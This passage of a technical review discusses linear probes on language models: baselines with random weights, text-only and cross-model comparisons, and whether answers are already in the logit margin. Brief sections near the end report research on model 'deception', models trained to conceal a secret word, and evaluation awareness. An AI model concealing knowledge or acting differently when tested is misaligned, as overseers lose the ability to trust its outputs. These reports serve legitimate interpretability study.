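| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$ | Sum of the two, minus 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A linear probe on these two units gives the product exactly. These weights were chosen by hand, but random ones work almost as well. For any weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, checking the four cases confirms that

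$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + M + s\,m\,x_1x_2\big)$$

where $M$ and $m$ are the larger and smaller of $|w_1|$ and $|w_2|$, and $s$ is the sign of $w_1w_2$. So every unit with random weights already contains some multiple of the product, mixed with the inputs, and a linear probe with a few such units can separate the two. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, three units are enough 15 times out of 16, and ten units fail about once in 260,000 draws. They fail only when every unit switches off for the same value of the same input, which leaves two of the four cases indistinguishable.

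A real layer receives far more than two features. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, and each random unit's output mixes together a little of every pair's product. Even so, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a randomly initialised network is very likely to compute the logical AND of every pair of yes-or-no input features in a single layer. If the features are coded as 0 and 1, the XOR of $a$ and $b$ is $a + b - 2(a \text{ AND } b)$, so a linear probe that can read both features and their AND can also read their XOR.

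*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a more general result. If a random network has enough units, then with high probability some linear readout recovers any sufficiently smooth property of the input to any desired accuracy. The number of units needed can be modest. In a simulation with two underlying coordinates, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from a random network about 100 units wide. By that width, the probe did as well on the random network as on a trained one.

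They propose also running the prediction backwards, to measure how much of the variance in the hidden states the coordinates explain. At a width of 1,024, the coordinates explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with a strong penalty on its weights, 78% in one trained without it and about 20% in a random network, although they were linearly decodable from all three. This check is harder to apply to hidden knowledge. A language model's hidden states also represent the topic, the grammar and much else, so a single yes-or-no answer would explain little of their variance even if the model used it.

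The theorem shows that a good readout exists, but not that a probe can learn it from 1,000 examples, and a novel's author is not a smooth function of its title. Random layers are therefore a serious rival explanation for a probe's accuracy on properties that depend on the words of the text, but a much weaker one for its accuracy on stored facts.

### Exclusive-ors in trained language models

Linear probes can also decode some XORs from trained language models, including XORs with no obvious use. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with LLaMA-2-13B on true and false statements about cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A model has no apparent reason to work out whether a statement begins with "Alice:" or contains "not", but not both. Yet linear probes classified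 this XOR, and the others in the post, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

The correctness of a proposed answer is often an XOR of simpler features. Suppose a prompt contains a film review followed by "The sentiment of this review is positive". That sentence is correct if "positive" matches the tone of the review. If the hidden states make combinations of words linearly decodable, a probe could do fairly well by combining "awesome" in the review with "positive" in the last sentence, even if the model never classified the review's sentiment.

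To test whether random computation could explain the result, the post repeated the experiment after shuffling the entries within each weight matrix. Shuffling keeps the same set of numbers but destroys what the model learned. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", since a given token always starts from the same vector. An XOR probe can reach 75% accuracy by detecting whether at least one of the two features is present, which gives the right answer in three of the four cases. The appropriate baseline is therefore 75%, and the XOR probe on the shuffled network did not exceed it.

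The two-input example might suggest the opposite. In the comments on the post, one reader reported passing vectors of 1s and −1s through ten random layers and finding that XORs became linearly decodable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Transformers' hidden states are redundant, but nobody in the discussion knew whether they were redundant enough for this to happen. Another reader objected that the scrambled network is a poor test of whether the XORs are accidental, because training may produce representations that are useful for many tasks, and XORs could be a by-product. The comparison rules out random computation as the explanation in LLaMA-2-13B, but it doesn't show that the model computes these XORs for a purpose.

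Other attempts gave weaker results. One reader tried an unnamed company's internal model and found that probes were above 90% accurate for each feature separately but at most 75% accurate for their XOR. In the very small model Pythia-70m, probes beat 75% only at the last layer of one checkpoint. Another commenter derived that hidden states need at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions to make every XOR of $n$ features linearly decodable, including XORs of three or more. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so it could do this for at most 24 features.

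The probe on the scrambled network also scored well below 50% at telling true statements from false ones, although a useless probe should score about 50%. The cause was probably the random split of a small, balanced dataset into training and test sets. Suppose five of ten statements about India are true, and the training set gets all five true ones and three false ones. The probe learns that statements about India tend to be true, so it tends to misjudge the two left for the test set, which are both false. The very low scores did not recur in a rerun with 10,000 new inputs.

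### A test against 100 untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them. The paper reports a similar result for BERT with random weights. A simple probe on its hidden states predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive.

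The paper's remedy is a significance test in which untrained networks take the place of guessing. The researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its cross-validated accuracy, $T_{\text{obs}}$. The researcher then gives the same architecture new random weights, trains a new probe on its hidden states, and repeats this $B$ times to get $T^{(1)}, \ldots, T^{(B)}$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

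With $B = 100$ untrained networks, if three do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or 0.04. If none do, it is 1/101, or 0.0099, the lowest value possible. The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one of the untrained ones, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any $B$.

The paper applied the test, with 100 random networks each time, to three kinds of property.

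- **Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained network clearly beat guessing, but none of the layers differed significantly from the untrained networks. At the usual 5% threshold, this means that at least five of the 100 did as well. Later layers came closer to passing.
- **Parts of speech, in BERT.** Only the middle layers passed, and by a much smaller margin than their lead over guessing.
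- **Latitude and longitude of named places, in Pythia-160m.** Here the researchers kept the trained input embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A linear regression on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. After the random layers, it explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the last layers passed the test.

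The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn from 1,000 labelled reviews that "awful" suggests a negative review. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) cites earlier work in which probes on a random-weight network reached 80.7% accuracy on a standard sentiment dataset. On the paper's own dataset, probes on random networks averaged 57.8%, but the best reached 76%, so comparing with a single untrained network could be badly misleading.

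Other studies found that training makes a large difference for grammar. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), probes on random networks were clearly more accurate than always guessing the most frequent label, but far less accurate than probes on trained networks. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) also reports considerably lower accuracy for probes on an untrained BERT. Researchers therefore have to measure the untrained-network baseline for each property.

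The baseline also depends on what the researcher randomises. If all the weights are random, the baseline accuracy reflects only what the text and the architecture provide. If the embeddings are trained and the layers above them are random, as in the Pythia experiment and in one by Voita and Titov on ELMo, it also reflects what the embeddings learned. The first baseline tests whether training added anything, and the second tests whether training the layers above the embeddings did. Researchers who claim that a network works out an answer from a whole question need the baseline with trained embeddings.

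A trained network can beat untrained ones by a margin that is statistically significant but small. In the Pythia experiment, the improvement was slight, but the trained network's last layer still scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks because their scores hardly varied. A study should therefore report how many points the trained network gains over the average untrained one, with a confidence interval that also reflects the limited number of test items.

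### Four baselines that are easy to confuse

Several procedures are called a "random baseline". The last column of this table shows each one applied to the XOR example, with ten random ReLU units as the hidden state and the product as the answer. The real probe scores 100% on this example, even though the network has learned nothing.

| Baseline | What the researcher changes | What a probe that beats it rules out | Score in the XOR example |
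|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Gives the network new random weights and retrains the probe | That the text and the architecture alone explain the probe's accuracy | 100% |
| Random Gaussian features | Replaces each item's hidden state with random numbers and retrains the probe | That the score comes from luck, or from a fault in the procedure | 50% |
| Random probe directions | Keeps the hidden states but draws the probe's weights at random | That almost any direction would do as well | 50% on average |
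| Shuffled labels | Keeps the hidden states, shuffles the labels and retrains the probe | That the score comes from luck, including luck in choosing the layer | 50% |

Only the random-weights baseline reveals the problem. A researcher who used any of the other three would correctly conclude that the probe had found something real, but might wrongly conclude that the network had learned it.

Gaussian features and shuffled labels both break every link between the hidden states and the labels, so they show what result the procedure gives when there is nothing to find. Shuffled labels are usually better because they keep the real hidden states, including the correlations between dimensions and layers. Unlike control tasks, neither method measures memorising. In theoretical work, "random features" usually means random functions of the input, as in Kutluozen and colleagues' theorem, and these are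 much closer to random weights than to random numbers.

The result can be far from 50% if the procedure includes a search. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, looked for single dimensions of the hidden state whose sign, positive or negative, separates words for one concept from the rest of the vocabulary. A useless dimension scores about 0.5. But when they replaced the concept with 50 random tokens and took the best dimension, 5% of such sets scored above a threshold of 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the model. Choosing the best of many dimensions accounts for most of this increase. With 50 tokens, the share with a positive sign has a standard error of about 0.07. The largest of 2,560 independent deviations is typically about 3.6 standard errors, or 0.25, and the score adds half of that to 0.5, giving 0.63. The best dimensions for real concepts averaged 0.85 to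 0.88, which is clearly higher, but by less than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

Comparing a probe with random directions tests whether the probe's particular direction matters. A 2023 forum post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, made this comparison for contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a direction representing truth without using labels. On some easy datasets, random directions averaged 75% accuracy. This is partly because researchers flip all the answers if accuracy is below 50%, since without labels the method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". If half of the random directions scored 30% and half scored 70%, the average would be 50% before flipping and 70% afterwards. One of the method's developers replied, fairly, that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random directions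 would do so well on most models and datasets.

Comparing with random directions can also show that a correlation is no larger than chance would give. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversation in six models, and checked whether the probe's score predicted that the model's output would mention being tested. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.134 for random directions. In four of the six models, the highest correlation for random directions was larger than the probe's.

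### What the text gives away

A researcher can also train a classifier on the text alone. Villuri and colleagues did this for a common type of study, in which a model writes answers and a probe on its hidden states predicts which ones are correct. They asked models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises. Their baseline used ten features of the written answer, covering its length, its format and whether it seemed complete. These are the AUROCs on new data, and the judges' rows are for the 4-billion-parameter model.

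| How answers were labelled | Ten text features | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Shared keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Language-model judges, strict | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Language-model judges, lenient | 0.970 | 0.837 |

This is because most of the wrong answers were the fragments mentioned earlier, which anyone could spot without knowing any logic. An AUROC of 0.82 should be compared here with 0.95 rather than with 0.5.

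The keyword labels caused a second problem, because a probe can predict them partly from an answer's length. Testing the probe on new kinds of problem does not reveal this, since longer answers tend to share more keywords with the reference there too. Villuri and colleagues found that the false signal persisted in this kind of test.

The hidden states almost certainly contain the answer's length and format too, so this result doesn't show that they contain less information than the ten features. A probe with thousands of weights needs many more examples than a classifier with ten, and correct answers were rare in this task. Adding the hidden states to the ten features brought no improvement, which is more telling. Villuri and colleagues say that this doesn't prove the hidden states are empty, only that studies of this design can't show otherwise.

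Text baselines don't always do so well. In Villuri and colleagues' yes-or-no version of the task, word overlap between the premises and the proposed conclusion gave an AUROC of 0.759, well below the probe's 0.964. On Gekhman and colleagues' factual questions, classifiers trained on the text alone performed at chance. The strength of this objection therefore depends on the task, and readers can't judge it when a study reports no text baseline.

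Probes that read the hidden state before the model starts to answer can still use the question's difficulty, though not the answer's length. In the same audit, four features, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every hidden-state probe at that position. A probe can predict a model's mistakes just by learning which questions are hard, so such predictions aren't evidence that the model detects its own mistakes.

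### Another model's hidden states

Difficulty is a property of the question, so a different model given the same question should represent it too. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used this in *Masked by Consensus* to test whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own success that other models' hidden states lack. They trained linear probes on hidden states at the last token of a question to predict whether a particular model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, would answer correctly. One probe used Llama's own hidden states. Others predicted Llama's success from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B or an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search.

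Across all test questions, a model's own states gave no reliable advantage in predicting its success. In the version of the experiment that added the larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma's own states beat the best alternative by about 0.02 in AUROC on three sets of factual questions. For the other three models, the difference ranged from −0.014 to +0.002. Gemma's states were also usually the best for predicting other models' success, so they may simply represent questions better.

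But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Evidence in Gemma's states that Gemma will answer correctly therefore also suggests that Llama will. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues kept the same probes but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows the AUROC from a model's own states minus the best AUROC from another model's states, averaged over layers. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

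| Model | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

On factual questions, a model's own states usually gave a small advantage over another model's. They gave no advantage in mathematics, and on GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, another model's states were clearly better for the three smaller models at the best layer. The advantage on facts was near zero in the early layers and began to grow at about layers 10 to 15. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the later layers reflect whether the model has retrieved the fact, which varies between models, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem can be detected from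 any model's states.

Another experiment supports the idea that much of the signal comes from the question. When the researchers replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of the margin by which their AUROC had exceeded 0.5, the level of chance. On the math problems in GSM1K, the probes fell to chance, presumably because nouns such as "savings account" give little indication of how hard a calculation is.

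The paper summarises the advantage on facts as about 5%, which is the difference in AUROC divided by the distance between the other model's AUROC and 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, so the distance must be 0.5. This puts the AUROC at 0.50 from another model's states and 0.534 from Gemma's own. The same calculation gives about 0.49 to 0.57 for a model's own states in all the significant cases, and 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. Since chance is 0.5, the probes could barely predict success on these questions, whichever model's states they used.

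Scoring only the disagreements also puts the other model's states at a disadvantage. A probe trained on Llama's states to predict Gemma's success learns to treat signs that Llama will succeed as signs that Gemma will too. On the disagreements this is wrong every time, because Gemma is right exactly when Llama is wrong. The probe's AUROC therefore falls, and a probe on Gemma's own states can score higher even if they contain nothing specific to Gemma. Ashuach and colleagues argue that the gap isn't due to the disagreements being harder, because harder questions should hurt both probes equally and the probes on other models' states lost more. But a misleading signal from the other model would produce the same pattern.

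A fairer test would train one probe on both models' hidden states together and another on the other model's states alone, then compare the probes on all the questions. Any improvement from using both would have to come from the model's own states. The same design could test a claim of hidden knowledge if the probes predicted the correct answer instead of the model's success. The other model would have to be no more knowledgeable than the first, since the answer could be easier to decode from a more knowledgeable model's hidden states.

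## Checking whether the answer is already in the output probabilities

A model that always answers YES may still give YES a higher score on items where YES is right than on items where it is wrong. The answers alone don't show this difference, so a probe that separates the two kinds of item can seem to detect information that is missing from the outputs. Comparing the probe with the logit margin (the YES logit minus the NO logit) is an easy check, because the margin takes one subtraction per item and no training.

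### Direction and threshold

If a model answers with the more likely of YES and NO, its answer is given by the sign of the margin $m = h \cdot (w_{\text{YES}} - w_{\text{NO}})$. These answers can be inaccurate because the direction $w_{\text{YES}} - w_{\text{NO}}$ is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the two kinds of item differ. The threshold of zero may also be in the wrong place. The margin may order the items well while nearly all its values lie on the same side of zero, so the model gives almost every item the same answer.

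A simple model shows how much each fault lowers accuracy. Suppose the final hidden states form two equally common Gaussian clouds, one for items whose right answer is YES and one for NO, rescaled so that each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and their centres are a distance $d'$ apart. The best linear probe projects each hidden state onto the line through the centres and puts its threshold at the midpoint, so its accuracy is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

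The readout projects onto its own direction, whose cosine with the best one is $c$. Along that direction the centres are only $cd'$ apart, but the spread is still 1. If the midpoint between the centres is $t$ standard deviations above zero, the margins of YES items are centred on $t + cd'/2$ and those of NO items on $t - cd'/2$. The model gets a YES item right if its margin is positive, which has probability $\Phi(cd'/2 + t)$, and a NO item right if its margin is negative, which has probability $\Phi(cd'/2 - t)$. Its accuracy is the average:

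$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{cd'}{2} - t\right) + \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{cd'}{2} + t\right)\right]$$

The AUROC of the margin is $\Phi(cd'/\sqrt{2})$, which doesn't contain $t$. With $d' = 3$, the best probe is 93% accurate, and four possible readouts give these results.

| Readout | $c$ | $t$ | Accuracy | AUROC of margin | Accuracy with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
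| Same as the best probe | 1 | 0 | 93% | 0.98 | 93% |
| Nearly perpendicular | 0.1 | 0 | 56% | 0.58 | 56% |
| Perfect direction, large offset | 1 | 4 | 50% | 0.98 | 93% |
| Some of each fault | 0.75 | 1 | 77% | 0.94 | 87% |

The probe is more accurate than the network's own answers by about 37 points for the nearly perpendicular readout and 43 for the offset one, so the size of the gap hardly distinguishes them. Moving the cut-off closes the gap completely for the offset readout but doesn't narrow it for the nearly perpendicular one.

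### The model that always answered YES

Villuri and colleagues designed their logic experiment to find out where the correct answer gets lost. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions. Of the 600 invalid ones, 527 reversed a statement's polarity, 46 replaced one thing with another from the premises, and 27 swapped two parts of the sentence, for example stating that the module built successfully and the application passed its tests when the application had built and the module had passed. The model also answered YES to 503 other invalid conclusions generated with simple rules. Listing NO before YES in the prompt changed nothing. When the researchers negated the question, which reverses every correct answer, the model still mostly answered YES and its accuracy fell to 38%.

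The probe's AUROC was 0.964 and the margin's was 0.887, so the margin already ordered the items well. The researchers then fitted one number, a cut-off $\tau$, and counted the answer as YES only if $m > \tau$. They tested the cut-off, like the probe, only on proof structures not used in the fitting. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, compared with 89.8% for the probe. So 31 points of the 39.8-point gap came from a misplaced cut-off, and about nine remained.

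These results also let us check the formula. The two classes were 1.72 standard deviations apart along the readout's direction and 2.28 along the probe's, so $c$ is 1.72/2.28, or 0.75. The formula then predicts an AUROC of 0.888 for the margin and an accuracy of $\Phi(0.86) = 80.5\%$ with the best cut-off, and both almost exactly match the measured values. The formula is less accurate for Qwen3-4B, where the separation was 3.74 along both directions. It predicts an accuracy of 97%, but the calibrated model scored 92.7%. Real margins evidently have more outliers on the wrong side of the cut-off than two Gaussian distributions would.

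The cosine has to be computed from rescaled hidden states, or from a ratio of separations as here. Hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so the raw angle is a poor measure of how well a readout works. The ordinary cosine between the readout's direction and the difference of the class means was 0.19 (79 degrees) in the smallest model and rose only to 0.26 (75 degrees) with size. The two directions stayed nearly perpendicular even though the 4-billion-parameter model's readout separated the classes as well as the probe did.

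### Logic or plausibility

A high AUROC on this task doesn't show that the model checked the logic, because a sentence with an unexpected "not" may look wrong even without the premises. To measure this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt and trained a probe on the conclusion alone. Its AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the matching probe with premises. With premises from a different problem, the AUROC was 0.828. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion looked on its own.

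How well the probe scored without premises depended on the kind of error. It reached 0.933 for negated conclusions but only 0.592 for role swaps, which keep the words and change who does what to whom. The probe with premises reached 0.915 on role swaps. There were only 46 of them, but this is the best evidence in the study that the hidden states represent whether a conclusion follows from the premises.

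Villuri and colleagues report the margin's AUROC for the whole set but not for role swaps alone. So the margin might mostly reflect plausibility, and the part of the signal that depends on the premises might not reach the output.

### Repairs that need no hidden states

If the threshold is the main problem, recentring the margins should help, and several methods of doing this did. Because half of the conclusions were valid, the researchers could put the cut-off at the median margin, which requires no labels for individual items. This also gave 81.0%.

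Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 81.9%. The mean margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The rank correlation between items' margins under the two prompts was 0.79, so the examples reordered some items, but most of the improvement came from the shift in the mean margin.

A popular correction, proposed by Zhao and colleagues in 2021, estimates a model's bias by giving it a prompt with a meaningless placeholder in place of the content, then removes that bias from its real answers. It failed here, giving an accuracy of only 55.9%, and the estimated bias varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. Anyone who tried only this correction would have wrongly concluded that calibration couldn't close the gap.

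Letting the model reason at length before answering raised its accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's accuracy without any reasoning. No cut-off on the original margins could achieve that, so the reasoning must have done more than shift the cut-off.

### Larger models and other prompts

The probe's advantage over the margin nearly disappeared in larger models.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
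|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, choosing the likelier of YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage (95% interval) | 0.057 to 0.096 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

The classifier's advantage of about 0.01 is small, given that it was trained on more than a thousand labelled items and the margin required no training.

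Villuri and colleagues varied the question's wording, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models to test whether the prompt or the model's ability controls accuracy. In the 90 combinations whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), and it was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. The formula makes some such relation inevitable if the margin's ordering is stable, so the effect of giving each prompt its own cut-off is more informative. For Qwen3-4B, this correction reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts from 10.7 points to 2.2.

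The other 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, the margin of Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.03. The model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions very well but attached the letters the wrong way round, so $c$ in the formula is negative. No cut-off helps, because the best one puts every item on the same side and scores 50%, roughly what the researchers got. Reversing all the answers would work, but a researcher would need some labelled items to know that.

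Training on human preferences doesn't seem to cause the offset. The 0.6-billion-parameter model had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations before any such training, and the 4-billion-parameter model had almost none.

### A task without plausible and implausible answers

Villuri and colleagues also built a task in which wrong answers can't be identified from the answer alone. An ant starts at the origin and makes moves such as three units left and two units up, and the model has to classify a proposed final position as right or wrong. Each wrong position is the true endpoint of some other path. A probe that saw only the proposed position had an AUROC of 0.500, which is chance level, as expected.

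Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was little signal to detect. This is a useful check on the method, because a probe that found strong "knowledge" of a calculation the model couldn't do would be suspect.

On paths of two or three moves, the AUROC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. This gap of about 0.12 is larger than the one on logic. Converting both AUROCs into separations with the formula gives a $c$ of about 0.4, and the best cut-off on the margin would be around 56% accurate, compared with 65% for the probe. So in the one task where plausibility can't help, more than half of the above-chance signal was missing from the margin. This fits poorly with the researchers' main conclusion that most of what people call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. The result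 comes from one small model on one task, but the same is true of the strongest evidence for that conclusion.

### Three regimes

When a model's answers are uninformative, Villuri and colleagues use the two AUROCs to distinguish three regimes.

| Regime | AUROC of margin | AUROC of probe | What they expect to repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new cut-off, or a prompt that recentres the margins |
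| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Only methods with access to hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing |

Most real cases are mixtures. Qwen3-0.6B showed mainly miscalibration on the logic task, with some concealment, and similar amounts of both on short ant paths. The reversed letters case fit none of the three categories.

A "concealed" answer may be one that the readout doesn't use or one that was lost in later layers. A probe on the final hidden state would distinguish the two. A different prompt might also bring a concealed answer into the margin, so the prediction that nothing works without internal access applies only to the prompts someone has tried. "Absent" means only that no linear probe found the answer.

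### An earlier explanation

Researchers were asking why probes and outputs disagree before this experiment. Some had described the disagreement as a kind of lying, in which the model represents the truth but outputs something else. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested that description on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old. These are the accuracies for GPT-J.

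| Questions | Output probabilities | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (general yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science questions, two options) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true or false statements) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

They sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model were. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the outputs do well on different questions. They reserved "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and said they didn't mean to attribute intention to the model. Such cases were rare except on CREAK. The improvement on SciQ from averaging the probe with the outputs also shows that the outputs contained information the probe had missed.

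Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's success to better calibration, meaning that when it gives an answer a probability of 70%, the answer is right about 70% of the time. But overconfidence alone can't lower accuracy, because doubling every margin makes a model far more confident without changing any answers. Answers change only if the margins shift towards "true" or "false", and a large shift would produce an accuracy like the 50.4% on CREAK. A model that confidently calls nearly every statement true would also produce many cases in the "deception" category, because it would be confidently wrong about false statements that the probe classifies correctly. The paper doesn't report the AUROC of the margin, which would show whether the output probabilities already separate true statements from false ones.

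It does report a different check. After fine-tuning on correct answers, GPT2-XL's own outputs were more accurate than the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from the probe's access to training examples.

### How common offsets are

Larger models have offsets too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current instruction-tuned and reasoning models have an extreme preference for "yes" and others for "no". The 8- to 27-billion-parameter models in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

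A preference for "yes" can have several sources, because a yes-or-no question ties together the model's verdict, the word that expresses it and that word's position in the prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied these three independently in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models on moral dilemmas. Bias from the form of the response was widespread but differed between models. A cut-off fitted to one prompt may therefore fail on another. In Villuri and colleagues' tests, a cut-off fitted to one wording was 77% to 83% accurate on wordings with similar offsets and 63% to 75% accurate on wordings whose offsets differed by two standard deviations.

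### Gaps that a constant offset can't explain

A constant offset cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' result on factual questions. Their measure compares right and wrong answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every answer's score leaves their order unchanged. The P(True) score, which is close to a logit margin, could have a very large offset and still do equally well on this measure.

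An offset that differs between candidate answers could still matter. For example, a model may give a famous company's name a high probability after almost any question about manufacturers. One way to correct for this is to subtract the answer's log probability after a generic question from its log probability after the real one. Gekhman and colleagues didn't include such a score. The probe did also beat P(True), which avoids part of the problem because the model only has to judge a name it is given.

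To guard against offsets on multiple-choice questions, Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats, kept the one with the most balanced predictions, and presented each question with its options in several orders. A general preference for option A therefore can't explain why their probe stayed about 20 points ahead on TruthfulQA. But shuffling the options doesn't remove a preference for a certain kind of answer, such as a popular misconception or a definite statement. Training the probe on labelled questions can correct for such a preference, so a fair baseline would be the model's own scores with a few trained corrections, one for each kind of answer.

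The clearest recent case of a probe beating the margin comes from video anomaly detection. In *Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave short clips to models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and computed the margin for each clip as the logit for "Abnormal" minus the logit for "Normal". They also trained a linear probe on the same final hidden state, using only labels for whole videos. For Qwen3.5-9B, the probe's AUROC was 0.885 on surveillance footage of crimes, compared with 0.771 for the margin, and 0.852 on computer-generated scenes, compared with 0.729. On a third set, of violent videos, average precision, which is higher when true anomalies rank near the top, was 0.876 for the probe and 0.729 for the margin.

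None of these measures depends on a cut-off, and the probe and the readout use the same vector, so the difference must come from direction. The formula gives a $c$ of about 0.6 on the first two sets. Huang and colleagues attribute over 96% of the difference to direction in every setting, but their calculation uses an ideal classifier fitted with frame-by-frame labels that neither the model nor the ordinary probe had. They also emphasise that the readout lies 76 degrees from the ideal direction, but the logic experiment showed that a perfectly good readout could lie at that angle too.

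The probe may be more accurate than the readout partly because it learns from its labels what the dataset's annotators meant by "abnormal". In one example, the model gave a fairly high score to a basketball player sitting on the floor, which is unusual but not what the annotators were looking for. A prompt that listed the relevant events, or showed a few examples, would test whether the model can use the annotators' definition too.

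Training can also lower an answer's output scores while leaving it decodable by a probe. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) studied "readers", language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The other model had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf", without saying it. In one set-up, a reader trained on an ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time. Readers trained on the model that was hiding the word named it 35% of the time, and the word's probability and rank in their outputs also fell. Linear probes could still decode the word from these readers' hidden states. This is close to the concealed regime, and a simple offset between two answers would not describe it, because the word's rank fell too.

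A large gap between a probe and some other output measure is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. Goel and colleagues' probes detected inserted arithmetic errors almost perfectly, while the best of six measures of output uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. But a model can be certain of its next word and still be able to say that an earlier step is wrong. The matching baseline would be to ask the model whether the previous step contains a mistake and take the margin between YES and NO.

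### Which output probabilities count

The phrase "already in the output probabilities" needs to be defined as carefully as "in the hidden states". A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, from a final hidden state with a few thousand entries. Together, these logits normally determine the hidden state exactly, and any linear probe on it can be rewritten as a weighted sum of logits. If a researcher may train a classifier on all the logits, any answer a linear probe can read from the final hidden state is in the outputs by definition.

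In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object, then trained probes on different numbers of logits. The logits for "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that change the answer, such as noise in the image. Probes trained on more logits could also recover the object's size and material, though the question was about neither.

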